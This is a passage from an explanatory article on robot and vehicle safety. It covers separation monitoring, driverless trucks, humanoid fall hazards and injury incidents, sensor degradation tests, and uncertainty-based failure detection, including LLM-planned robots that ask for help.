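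This difference accounts for much of the method's potential. The arm has a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 meters per second squared. If it approaches a stationary person at 1 meter per second, the conventional formula requires a separation of 1.48 meters. The barrier function requires only 0.60 meters because it is calculated as if the person will stay still. If she suddenly steps toward the arm, the controller has less than a meter in which to react.

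Three controllers ran in simulation on the same recorded human movements, each for 15,000 seconds, or just over four hours. The robot, a ceiling-mounted UR10e, repeated a pick-and-place task. The conventional controller reduced its speed using the usual SSM formula and never left its path. One barrier controller could leave the path freely. The other slowed down along the path and could deviate from it only within a narrow tube.

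| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average speed relative to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional SSM | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier function, free to deviate | 994 | 63% | Not applicable |
| Barrier function, kept near the path | 789 | 93% | 81% |

The controller that could deviate freely from the path was the fastest, but it missed more than a third of its waypoints and swerved into the operator's workspace. Keeping the robot near its path reduced the average path error from 3.8 to 1.4 centimeters in simulation and from 2.3 to 1.1 centimeters on the real arm.

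These results probably overstate the gain in useful work. A lap in which the robot misses the point where it should pick up a part may produce nothing, so the 789 laps are not directly comparable with the 41 complete ones. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. On the same path, laps should rise roughly in proportion to average speed, but speed rose about fivefold and laps rose 19-fold.

The safety results are also mixed. In Parma and colleagues' recording from the real robot, the arm was sometimes still moving toward the person when *h* was negative, although they conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety". The person had approached faster than the controller predicted, and the arm could not reverse immediately because its acceleration was limited. In most of these cases it braked and then moved away. The guarantee therefore holds only while the prediction is right and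 the motors can deliver the required braking. The researchers suggest increasing the minimum distance to cover such errors, which would reduce productivity somewhat.

The optimizer also has to finish within two milliseconds, because the controller updates its command 500 times a second. It missed this deadline in 0.0004 percent of cycles, or about once every eight minutes. After a miss, the robot repeats its previous command for one cycle. A single repetition hardly matters, but a certified system would need a separate monitor that stops the arm if the failures continue.

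### What separation costs in productivity

A protective field that is too large stops the robot for people who are only walking past, while one that is too small forces the robot to run slowly so that it can stop within the shorter distance. Braking harder can solve this for a light arm, but with a heavy payload the drives and the grip on the workpiece limit how hard the robot can brake. The best field size therefore depends on how many people walk by, which designers don't know when they plan the cell.

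Bajrami and colleagues measured this traffic with a camera in two working cells at different companies. Their software tracked each person over several production shifts and classified them as working at the cell or just passing. It then replayed the recorded movements against each possible field and counted the stops each would have caused. It chose the field with the lowest total penalty from stops and reduced speed. In one cell, the recommended separation was 1.435 meters instead of 1.744. The camera never controlled the robot, and a safety engineer had to review every recommendation, so tracking errors could make a recommendation less useful but could not disable the installed protection.

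Productivity rose by an average of 9 percent across the two cells. The study describes no comparison cell, so other changes during the test period may have contributed to the increase. Confidentiality agreements kept the underlying data private, and the researchers call the figures indicative.

Larger gains have come from methods that adjust the zones while the robot moves. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Scalera and colleagues that reduced total task time by up to 60.8 percent compared with a fixed-distance implementation of ISO/TS 15066, and by up to 26.5 percent compared with another method that adjusted its zones. Those laboratory results assumed nearly ideal tracking of people, while the camera in the factory cells had blocked views and unpredictable traffic. This partly explains the gap between 60.8 and 9 percent, although the two methods also differ.

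A factory may not want to change an approved cell even for a real gain. The researchers could not recruit test customers beyond the two companies because firms worried about data protection and did not want to repeat a risk assessment they had already passed. The study cites a 2025 survey of German system integrators in which 66 percent expected safety data to help with risk assessment, but only 32 percent thought reassessing a cell already in operation was worthwhile. Using such data to plan a new cell avoids this problem, but the designer then has to estimate the traffic from similar workplaces.

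### Combining separation with force limits

All of these measurements compare one form of SSM with another. The choice between SSM and power and force limiting (PFL) depends mainly on how often people are near the robot. Suppose SSM lets an arm move at 1 meter per second when nobody is near and stops it otherwise, while PFL limits it to 0.25 meters per second all the time. Combining the two lets the arm move at 1 meter per second when nobody is near and at 0.25 when someone is. The table gives the average speeds in meters per second, ignoring the time lost in slowing down and restarting.

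| Share of time someone is near | SSM alone | PFL alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) alone is faster than power and force limiting (PFL) alone when people are near the robot less than three quarters of the time. Hartmann and colleagues also expect SSM or ordinary fences to remain the better choice for many fast applications. Jobs that need a worker's hands within the moving arm's reach still require PFL.

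In this simple model, the combination is never slower than either method alone. It saves little floor space, because the robot in the example must still slow to 0.25 meters per second before anyone can touch it, which requires a separation of 1.71 meters instead of 1.84. The advantage is that the robot keeps working when a person comes closer. A designer can also reserve the full stop for the most sensitive parts of the body, so that the arm keeps moving slowly near a worker's hands but stops if her head comes near.

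The combination is safe only if both methods work. If the sensor misses someone, the arm may hit them at full speed, well above the contact limits. The combination doesn't help with an arm that carries a knife, which has to stop before anyone can reach it.

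## Mobile and walking robots, for which cutting power can be dangerous

An arm bolted to the floor can usually lose motor power without creating a new hazard. A mobile robot that loses power may stop on a ramp, in front of a fire exit or against a person, and one that balances on two legs falls over. The designer has to decide where and in what posture the robot should stop, and it usually needs power to reach that place and posture.

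### Warehouse vehicles

ISO 3691-4 is the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include most of the automated vehicles that carry goods around warehouses. It excludes trucks on public roads, trucks intended for public zones and trucks that a person controls remotely (ISO, 2023).

These vehicles usually carry a laser scanner that triggers a stop when something enters a protective field ahead. The field must be at least as long as the stopping distance, so the safety controller selects a longer field as the vehicle speeds up. The table assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 meters per second squared.

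| Speed | Travel before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 6 cm | 3 cm | 9 cm |
| 1 m/s | 20 cm | 33 cm | 53 cm |
| 2 m/s | 40 cm | 133 cm | 173 cm |

With a single field long enough for 2 meters per second, the vehicle could never slowly approach a loading station. But a field that is too short for the actual speed gives no real protection, which is one reason the standard has a clause on overspeed detection. If a heavy load halved the deceleration, the vehicle would need 3.07 meters to stop from its top speed.

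These distances are enough for a person standing still. Someone walking toward the vehicle at 1.6 meters per second would cover another 2.5 meters while it slowed from 2 meters per second to a stop.

A pressure-sensitive bumper reacts only on contact, so the vehicle has to stop before the bumper fully compresses. With 10 centimeters of travel, the same brakes and a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, the vehicle could go no faster than about 0.5 meters per second. Bumpers therefore work best on slow vehicles or as a backup for a scanner.

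Many vehicles resume by themselves once the detection field has been clear for a moment, because needing a manual reset after every pedestrian would leave them blocking the aisle for much of the day. They need a manual reset only after a bumper contact or an emergency stop. Automatic restart is risky for a worker who crouches beside the wheels to pull out a strip of plastic wrap, because the field in front of the vehicle may not cover that spot. ISO 3691-4 has a clause on avoiding automatic restart, and according to Pilz, the current edition also specifies maximum distances between emergency stop devices. This could help someone pinned against a rack by the vehicle and able to reach only a short way.

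### Zones, ramps and exits

The safety of a driverless truck depends heavily on the building it operates in. To pick up a pallet, the truck has to drive closer to it than the protective field normally allows, so the controller may have to shrink the field or switch it off. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a testing company, says that ISO 3691-4 distinguishes restricted, hazard and confined zones, sets requirements for each, such as truck speed, and takes into account whether person detection is active. Pilz adds that higher speeds in restricted zones require a detailed hazard analysis and extra protective measures.

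The manufacturer can't guarantee any of this alone. According to a summary of the standard by Fabrico, a vendor, the integrator or the company that operates the site is responsible for the routes, the zones and the risk assessment. If someone leaves a pallet at the edge of an aisle, pedestrians can no longer step aside there, even though the truck still works as designed.

On a ramp, a brake held closed by springs is safer than one that needs current to stay closed. Gravity pulls a 500-kilogram vehicle down a five-degree slope with a force of about 430 newtons, and a worn brake might let it roll.

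Keeping exits clear is harder, because a vehicle that blocks one may be working properly. If a fire alarm stopped every vehicle at once, one of them could block an escape door. It is better for the fleet software to send the vehicles to parking places first, as long as the routes are clear of people. When a vehicle has stopped against a person, staff need a way to release the brakes or back the vehicle off slowly.

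### An arm on a moving base

Robots that combine an arm with a mobile base fall partly outside ISO 10218, as noted in the ISO proposal for a standard on balancing robots. ANSI/RIA published a US standard for such machines, *Industrial Mobile Robots*, in 2020, and ISO has a working draft for industrial mobile robots that are neither trucks nor balancing machines.

The speeds of the arm and the base can add up. If each moves toward a person at 1 meter per second, the gripper approaches at 2 meters per second. With the reaction time, deceleration and allowances from the earlier example of speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the protective separation distance grows from 1.84 to 2.87 meters. The arm may also reach beyond or above the scanner's field.

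Braking hard can tip the robot over. If the combined center of mass is at height *h* and a horizontal distance *b* behind the front wheels, the robot starts to tip when its deceleration exceeds

*a* = *gb*/*h*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With *b* at 0.3 meters and the arm folded so that *h* is 0.6 meters, the limit is 4.9 meters per second squared. Raising the arm with a part in the gripper might increase *h* to 1 meter, which lowers the limit to 2.9. On a five-degree downhill slope it falls to 2.1, and the robot then needs almost a meter to brake from 2 meters per second.

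The simplest remedy is an interlock that lets the arm move only while the base is stationary and the base travel only while the arm is folded. This takes some extra time, but it allows the designer to assess the two kinds of motion separately.

### How much energy a falling humanoid releases

ISO describes a robot as having "actively controlled stability" if it needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The term covers humanoids, four-legged robots and self-balancing wheeled robots.

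The investor-research firm Sacra lists the Figure 03, a humanoid made by the US company Figure AI, at 61 kilograms and 5 feet 8 inches (1.73 meters). Suppose its center of mass is at half its height and drops by 0.75 meters when the robot falls flat. The energy released is

*E* = *mgh* = 61 × 9.81 × 0.75 ≈ 450 joules,

where *h* is now the drop in height.

For a fixed arm, the force limits and tissue stiffnesses in ISO/TS 15066 imply energy limits of 2.5 joules for the back, 0.5 for a free hand and 0.13 for a clamped hand. The fall releases about 180 times the limit for the back.

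The comparison is crude, since the floor and the robot's own structure absorb part of the energy. A fairer case is a person hit by the falling robot. If the robot topples like a stiff rod, it has released 69 joules by the time it leans at 30 degrees, and its head has moved 0.87 meters sideways. In the two-mass model used for arms, about two thirds of that energy would go into the tissue of the person's back, which is 18 times the limit. A robot whose knees buckle would probably hit less hard. A robot that was walking at 1.2 meters per second would have up to 44 joules more.

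Even a smaller humanoid, weighing 35 kilograms and standing 1.3 meters tall, would release roughly 190 joules in a fall. Four-legged robots are less dangerous on flat ground, where a 30-kilogram robot whose body drops 35 centimeters releases about 100 joules, mostly straight down. But if the same robot loses power on a staircase and tumbles down 2 meters, it releases almost 600 joules.

### Ways to stop a robot that has to balance

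A robot can avoid falling when its motors lose power by sitting or kneeling first, provided the final posture is stable without motor torque. But it needs time to do this. Suppose a humanoid reacts in 0.1 seconds, takes 2 seconds to kneel, and could reach 1.73 meters by falling. A person walking toward it covers 3.4 meters in those 2.1 seconds, so the robot has to start kneeling when the person is 5.1 meters away to keep them out of reach. Allowing for sensor errors or outstretched arms would increase this distance.

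A staged shutdown applies the same idea to faults and emergency stops. The robot first lowers itself under control, and a timer then cuts the power, much as in a category 1 stop. Boston Dynamics offers this option on its four-legged robot Spot, alongside a stop that cuts the power immediately. A staged shutdown requires working motors, joint sensors and balance software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop. It is also too slow when the robot is crushing someone's hand. Designers have to decide in advance which faults justify cutting the power immediately and letting the robot fall, and a bystander who presses a red button is unlikely to know which kind of stop it triggers.

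The mechanical case for both methods is good, but it doesn't show that they are reliable. An arm's brakes close when current stops, whereas kneeling requires dozens of correct movements in sequence. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists fault-tolerant control for hardware failures and falls among recent research trends, but finds that the adaptation of key safety standards in this research lags behind the technology. A performance level would require a figure for how often a robot kneels safely after a motor fault, and laboratory success at recovering from a push doesn't establish that figure.

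Separation zones protect people whether the robot kneels or collapses, because nobody can come within falling distance. A fence enforces this distance without software, and scanners can enforce it with the methods already used for robot arms. However, the robot then can't work among people, and many buyers want a humanoid mainly for that purpose.

A wheeled base with a wide enough footprint doesn't fall over when it loses power, unlike one that balances on two wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, said in a talk covered by ZDNet Korea that statically stable robots stay upright when the power goes off. Wheeled robots can still tip over if they brake too hard, and they can't climb stairs. For a factory with flat floors, though, wheels are the best-supported of these options, because safety no longer depends on the balance controller.

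### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

ISO 25785-1 is to be the first international safety standard for industrial robots that must balance to stay upright. According to the original proposal, such robots were already in use, but the standard for driverless trucks excluded them and the standard for service robots did not cover industrial sites. ISO approved the project in May 2025. By early 2026, more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, and Franklin gave a target publication date of about May 2028.

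In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft under consultation. DIN lists a project for a European version, which began in January 2026. The text can still change substantially, so a manufacturer that claims to meet the standard today can only be claiming to meet a draft.

Even the finished standard will not cover many humanoids. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it excludes robots whose travel is solely under an operator's control. A remote-controlled humanoid at a public show is therefore outside its scope on both counts. The integration of robots into finished applications will need a second part of the standard.

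### Humanoid incidents in 2025 and 2026

Several of the documented injuries happened at such shows. On November 12, 2025, a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, during her kindergarten class's visit. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that she needed three stitches and, according to her family, lost four teeth. The family says the robot suddenly moved forward while a staff member was controlling it remotely. A museum official said the operator "did not properly judge the safe distance" and had operated the robot incorrectly.

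中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in the magazine China Newsweek, adds that a manager at the operating company said the robot was made by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. A museum official had described the operator as still in a training phase, and the family had asked for proof of qualifications but received none. The manager of another venue, quoted under a pseudonym, said there had been no solid barrier, warning line or dedicated attendant.

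These accounts agree about the injury and that the robot was remotely controlled. The museum, which has an interest in how blame is divided, attributed the injury to operator error, and neither article describes an independent technical investigation. It is also unclear whether the parties settled. City News Service reported that they had not agreed on compensation after more than nine months. The family was asking for 150,000 yuan, and the company was offering 20,000 plus medical costs. However, OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), which carries an AI-generated summary, mentions a settlement.

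Other cases in 2026 followed a similar pattern:

- In February, a humanoid about 1.6 meters tall left its planned path at a shopping center in Chengdu and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue bruising. China Newsweek reports that there was no physical barrier.
- In March, a dancing humanoid hit a child in the face with its arm at a shopping mall, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). This AI-generated summary attributes the blow to a failure to detect the child.
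- On June 1, a humanoid performing martial arts kicked a boy in the abdomen at an amusement park in Urumqi. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that he was not seriously injured and that his mother criticized the staff for reacting slowly. The AI Incident Database lists the Unitree G1 as the alleged model.

In these shows, the operator often did the job of a factory's proximity interlock, but a child can step into range faster than an operator can react with a remote control. The venue manager whom China Newsweek interviewed has his staff clear the area before large movements and assigns both an operator and a safety attendant to every show. But he said the industry has no common standard and such precautions are voluntary. A barrier set back by more than the robot's reach would have kept spectators away from the kicks, and one strong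 enough to stop the robot would also have helped in Chengdu.

Falls have caused injuries too. Futurism describes a G1 that lost its balance in front of a crowd earlier in 2026, fell and thrashed its limbs, striking a man in the nose. Cutting the power would have been dangerous while the robot was upright, but it was the right response once the robot was on the floor. A shutdown function must therefore detect when a fall has ended, so that the balance controller stops attempting to recover near spectators.

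Engineers are also at risk. In December 2025, a G1 kicked an engineer during a test in which it copied human movements, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). A robot that copies movements will also copy a kick, so a person within reach can get hurt even when the software works as intended.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The lawsuit against Figure AI concerns harm its robots could do to a person, rather than an actual injury. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

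According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the company's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also alleges that the company "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors. Mike Kalil's blog post on the complaint, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, identifies the robot as the Figure 02 and says that the alleged forces occurred during testing.

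Figure AI answers that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and that his allegations are falsehoods which it will discredit in court.

The force claim is physically plausible, since many industrial arms can also break bones. Fracturing a skull generally takes thousands of newtons, while the limit for contact with the face is 65 newtons. But the danger from a strong robot depends on what keeps it from using that strength near people, and press accounts of the complaint give no measured force, speed or contact area that would let an outsider judge it. The court may not settle this either, because it can decide a retaliation case based on why the company dismissed him, without determining how hard the robot can hit.

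## How a machine recognizes that its sensing has become unreliable

Every separation distance and protective field described so far depends on a measurement. If low sun blinds a camera and its software reports an empty aisle, the robot keeps its speed, even if the formula for its speed limit is good. A machine therefore needs to check its own sensing, and the right check depends on what has gone wrong.

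| What has gone wrong | Example | Usual check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor is broken | A camera keeps sending the same frozen image | Self-test | Dirt, or a sensor that has shifted on its mount |
| The sensor works but has a poor view | Glare, fog or mud on the cover | Blockage detection | Dirt that weakens the signal without blocking it |
| The view is good but the software misreads it | The software confidently takes a white trailer for sky | Comparison with another sensor, or out-of-distribution detection | Errors that both sensors share, or mistakes about familiar-looking things |

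### Self-tests and blockage detection

A self-test compares part of the sensor's output with a known answer. The electronics check their own memory and voltages, some radars feed a test signal into their receiver, and the computer checks that new data keep arriving. There is no known answer for the road ahead, so a sensor with mud on its cover can pass all of these tests.

A car can detect a blocked sensor from symptoms in the data, such as a camera image without sharp edges or a period with hardly any radar echoes. Harmless scenes can produce the same symptoms. An empty desert road, for example, also returns few echoes. Designers can avoid false warnings by making the system wait until the symptoms have lasted for some time, but if the sensor really is blocked, the car keeps driving with degraded sensing during the wait.

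Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues at Virginia Tech tested how production cars cope with lasting dirt and damage on their sensors, rather than passing glare or fog, in a study for NHTSA (*Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, 2025). They first tried simulated degradations on separate cameras, radars and lidars. They then fixed panels coated with materials such as road tar, body filler, epoxy or spruce needles in front of the forward radar of three cars, left the windshield camera clear, and drove each car at 25 miles per hour toward a soft dummy vehicle.

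| Car | Tests with a degraded radar in which automatic braking failed | Fault warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 14 | Yes, but late |
| 2 | 0 of 15 | Never |
| 3 | 0 of 15 | Yes |

In car 1, the collision warning and the automatic braking always failed together. The researchers then repeated the test with the heaviest coating of steel-reinforced epoxy to see whether the car would report the fault. The car reported it after about three more runs, or roughly 15 minutes. At 60 miles per hour, a driver would travel 15 miles in that time without knowing that the automatic braking had failed.

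Car 3 reported a fault although its braking still worked, while car 2 braked every time and reported nothing. Car 2's diagnostics may have classed the radar as good enough or may have missed the coating. A driver can't tell which happened, so the absence of a warning light is weak evidence that the sensors are fine.

The amount of dirt is also a poor guide to its effect. In lane-keeping tests with coatings in front of the camera, a medium layer of sealant on car 3 caused hardly any errors, while a thin layer and a thick one both did. Some coatings even reduced the position error of a separate radar, perhaps because they filtered out weak stray echoes. And car 1 failed to detect the dashed left lane line about 60 percent of the time with nothing in front of its camera. A blockage detector that measured only how much of the lens was dirty would therefore predict the system's performance badly.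 (The lane tests used two cars and one run per condition, so the details may not hold for other cars.)

Several manufacturers told the researchers that their systems switch off when a health check finds degraded performance, and that the driver is still responsible for safe operation. Switching off is reasonable for a feature that only assists, if the check works promptly. Some of the worst degradation is invisible from outside the car, such as the loss of radar range that body filler from a bad repair, or grime built up behind the bumper, can cause.

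### Comparing sensors, and the dispute over cameras alone

A second sensor can reveal errors that cannot be detected from the first sensor's data alone. If the radar measures a solid object 40 meters ahead and the camera software reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison works only where the two cover the same area and can measure the same thing. Radar cannot detect painted lane lines, for example, so it cannot help when dirt on the windshield hides them from the camera.

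The designer also has to decide what the car should do when the sensors disagree. Suppose the camera misses 1 percent of obstacles, the radar misses 2 percent, and the misses are independent. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.02 percent of them, but it also brakes for every false detection by either sensor. If it brakes only when both agree, it avoids most false braking but misses about 3 percent of obstacles.

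The calculation optimistically assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If wet snow covers both sensors 0.1 percent of the time, the snow alone causes five times as many joint misses as the calculation predicts.

The case for relying on cameras alone, as Tesla does, starts with the problem that different sensors can disagree. Radar produces a coarse picture and can report a bridge or a metal sign as an obstacle, so adding it may give the software more false alarms to sort out. Cameras provide far more detail, and road signs, brake lights and lane markings were designed for human eyes. A car with one kind of sensor is also cheaper, so more people can afford its safety features.

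Supporters of combining several sensor types reply that different sensors fail for different reasons. For example, glare that ruins a camera image hardly affects radar. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) cites a crash analysis by Abdel-Aty and Ding in which automated vehicles did better than human drivers in rain, probably thanks to sensors such as radar. But their accident rate at dawn and dusk was 5.25 times that of human drivers. Changing light is the likely cause, so extra sensors evidently don't remove every problem with light.

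The Virginia Tech tests partly support each side of the dispute. Two of the cars kept braking with a badly degraded radar, probably because of their cameras. The third also had a clean camera but failed, so the usefulness of a second sensor depends on the software that combines the two. The tests cannot settle the dispute, because all three cars had both sensors and the coatings in the braking tests covered the radar. A direct test would cover the camera and compare cars with and without radar.

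The argument for using several kinds of sensors is stronger on the narrower question of recognizing a poor view. A camera-only car, such as the Teslas in NHTSA's visibility investigation, has to assess the quality of an image from the image itself. In a car that also has radar, an echo from something the camera missed is independent evidence that the view is poor. A camera-only car could compensate by slowing down whenever its image is doubtful, but it would then slow down often.

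### Confident mistakes

Most perception software attaches a confidence to each result, and one safeguard is to distrust results with low confidence. This works only if the confidence reflects how often the software is right. In a calibrated system, about 80 percent of the results assigned 80 percent confidence are correct. Engineers can check calibration on test images and rescale the confidence values if necessary.

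Calibration is an average, however, so a well-calibrated detector can still be far too confident in some conditions. Suppose a detector assigns 95 percent confidence to each of 1,000 images. It is right on 891 of the 900 images in clear weather and on 59 of the 100 with glare. With 950 correct results, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is wrong on 41 percent of the images with glare.

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether the input resembles the training data. One common method stores the internal features that a neural network computed for its training images. It then measures how far a new image's features lie from the nearest stored ones and raises an alarm if the distance is too great.

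The weakness of this method is that it measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. A carton in a new color may be far from the training data but harmless. A life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van may be so close to the training data that the software brakes as if it were a real cyclist.

### Conformal prediction and the robot that asks

A robot can also use its uncertainty to decide when to ask a person for help. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system that does this for robots that plan with a large language model. In their example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Microwaving the metal bowl could start a fire, and it takes only a few seconds to ask which one the person meant.

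The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here." The model then assigns a confidence to each of the five. These confidences may be badly calibrated, so the system uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns them into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one:

1. The researchers collect *N* example scenes and mark the right option in each.
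2. For each scene, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the confidence that the model assigned to the right option. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the scores from low to high. If they can accept a failure rate of *ε*, the cutoff *q* is the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up.
4. In a new scene, the prediction set contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*.

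With 400 scenes and an accepted failure rate of 15 percent, the cutoff is the 341st score. If that score is 0.8, every option with a confidence of at least 0.2 enters the set. If the model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both enter, and the robot asks the person which one they meant. If it instead assigns them 0.90 and 0.06, only the plastic bowl enters, and the robot goes ahead.

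The method works because, if the new scene comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The set of options contains the right one if the score is among the lowest 341, which has a probability of 341/401, or just over 85 percent. This figure is an average over all the example sets the researchers might have collected, so they use a slightly stricter cutoff to make the 85 percent guarantee hold with 99 percent probability for the one example set they have.

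This argument does not require a good language model, because a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often rather than fail more often. In a kitchen experiment with a target success rate of 85 percent, the robot using the language model PaLM-2L chose an acceptable plan in 87 percent of cases and asked for help in 67 percent. With GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias toward the last two options on the list, the rate of acceptable plans was still 87 percent, but the system asked for help in 86 percent of cases. The GPT-3.5 version was not tested on the real robot.

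Even with the better model, a robot may ask many questions. In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, of which the model had only a partial description. The robot met its target of 75 percent almost exactly, but it asked for help at 58 percent of steps and in 92 percent of trials. The same planner succeeded in 41 percent of trials without any help, so in at least 33 percent of trials the robot asked questions it didn't need to ask.

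The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, not how the robot carries it out, and it assumes that the person answers correctly. In the kitchen, PaLM-2L chose an acceptable plan in 87 percent of cases, but the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks. The guarantee also counts all failures equally, so the permitted 15 percent could be misplaced apples or metal bowls in the microwave.

The method assumes that new scenes come from the same source as the examples, and this assumption fails in new conditions. Suppose the researchers collected their 400 scenes in daylight, and the robot now works under a lamp that makes the metal bowl look like white plastic. The language model works from a text description of the scene. If that text lists two plastic bowls, it gives the model no basis for ruling out either one as unsafe. The robot may then be confident and not ask, or it may ask a question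 that doesn't mention the metal. The 85 percent figure no longer applies, and nothing in the method signals this. Someone has to recognize the change and calibrate again. Labeling each set of examples took Ren and colleagues between 1.5 and 4 hours.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

Vision-language-action models are learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *SAFE* (2025), which proposes a detector for their failures, reports that they succeed in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at tasks from their training but in only 30 to 60 percent at new ones. A detector that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure is of little use for these models, because general-purpose policies are meant to attempt new tasks.

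*SAFE* detects failures from the policy's internal features, which change when an attempt goes wrong, for instance when the gripper drops a pot. These changes are similar across different tasks. The researchers trained a small neural network on the features from both successful and failed attempts. At each step, the network computes a failure score in less than a millisecond. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold so that the score should stay below it in a chosen share of successful attempts.

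On tasks it had not been trained on, the detector gave a random failed attempt a higher failure score than a random successful one about 78 percent of the time, averaged over four simulated benchmarks. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the best competing method reached 74. This measure summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so it doesn't give a single detection rate or false-alarm rate. The limit on false alarms is based on familiar tasks and isn't guaranteed to hold on new ones.

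FAIL-Detect, the method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), learns only from successful attempts, which is useful because nobody can list every way a robot might fail. Its best balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of successful attempts that pass without an alarm, so 76 percent could mean that the detector catches 76 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 24 percent of successful attempts. *SAFE* adapted the two best-scoring methods from this line of work to several tasks at once, and both did worse than its own detector on new tasks.

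All of these detectors flag failed tasks rather than danger. An arm that puts the pot in the right place but hits someone's elbow on the way counts as successful. Some alarms also come only after the object has slipped out of the gripper. The 2026 contact predictor MAIA is meant to warn earlier, but detectors of this kind are still better suited to preventing wasted time than injuries.

### Why most alarms can be false

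When errors are rare, even a detector that catches most of them can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a machine makes a serious perception error in 1 of 1,000 decisions, and a detector catches 95 percent of these errors and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the correct decisions. In 100,000 decisions, it would catch 95 of the 100 errors and raise 1,998 false alarms in the 99,900 correct decisions. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or 4.5 percent, would be real.

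Reducing false alarms would help much more than making the detector more sensitive. With the false-alarm rate still at 2 percent, the share of real alarms would rise only to 4.8 percent even if the detector caught every error. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent before half of the alarms were real.

The share also depends on how often the machine fails. The table compares this detector with one that has a detection rate of 76 percent and a false-alarm rate of 24 percent, one combination that gives FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy.

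| How often the machine fails | Real alarms, 95% detection and 2% false alarms | Real alarms, 76% detection and 24% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 76% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 0.3% |

*SAFE* collected 30 successful and 30 failed attempts for each task on a real robot, and this even split corresponds to the top row of the table. As a policy improves, it moves down the table, and a larger share of the same detector's alarms are false.

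When few alarms are real, the operator who answers them soon comes to expect false ones. If the machine makes a decision every 10 seconds, an eight-hour shift brings about 60 alarms, of which fewer than three are real. After 20 false alarms, the operator has good reason to assume that the next is false too, and will probably check it less carefully or dismiss it unread. If she checks only half of the alarms, she and the detector together catch 47.5 percent of the errors instead of 95 percent.

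A less sensitive detector can then be the safer choice. One that caught 70 percent of errors with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would raise about five alarms per shift, two of them real. She could take every alarm seriously, so she and the detector together would catch 70 percent of errors.

Another remedy is to raise an alarm only if the detector flags two decisions in a row. This would cut the rate of false alarms from 2 percent to 0.04 percent if they were independent, but they usually aren't, because the reflection that caused the first one is still there 10 seconds later. Taking the conditions into account is often more useful. If errors occur in 1 of 20 decisions in low sun, the original detector is right in 71 percent of its alarms there, so the machine could call a person in low sun and respond to the same alarm in another way at noon.

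### Slowing down, narrowing the ODD, stopping or asking

A mostly false alarm can still be worth acting on if the response is cheap enough.

| Response | What a false alarm costs | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A little time | The sensor still works, but at shorter range |
| Narrow the ODD | Some routes or maneuvers for a while | One function is doubtful, such as detecting cars from behind |
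| Stop | Lost production or a blocked lane | The machine can no longer detect what is ahead |
| Ask a person | Someone's attention | There is time to wait, and the person has information that the machine lacks |

When fog or glare shortens the distance at which a car can reliably detect an obstacle, the car can slow down to match. A car traveling at 90 kilometers per hour, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 meters per second squared, can stop within 75 meters. If the reliable range falls to 30 meters, the highest safe speed is 54 kilometers per hour, and at 10 meters it is 28 kilometers per hour. The main difficulty is measuring the reliable range.

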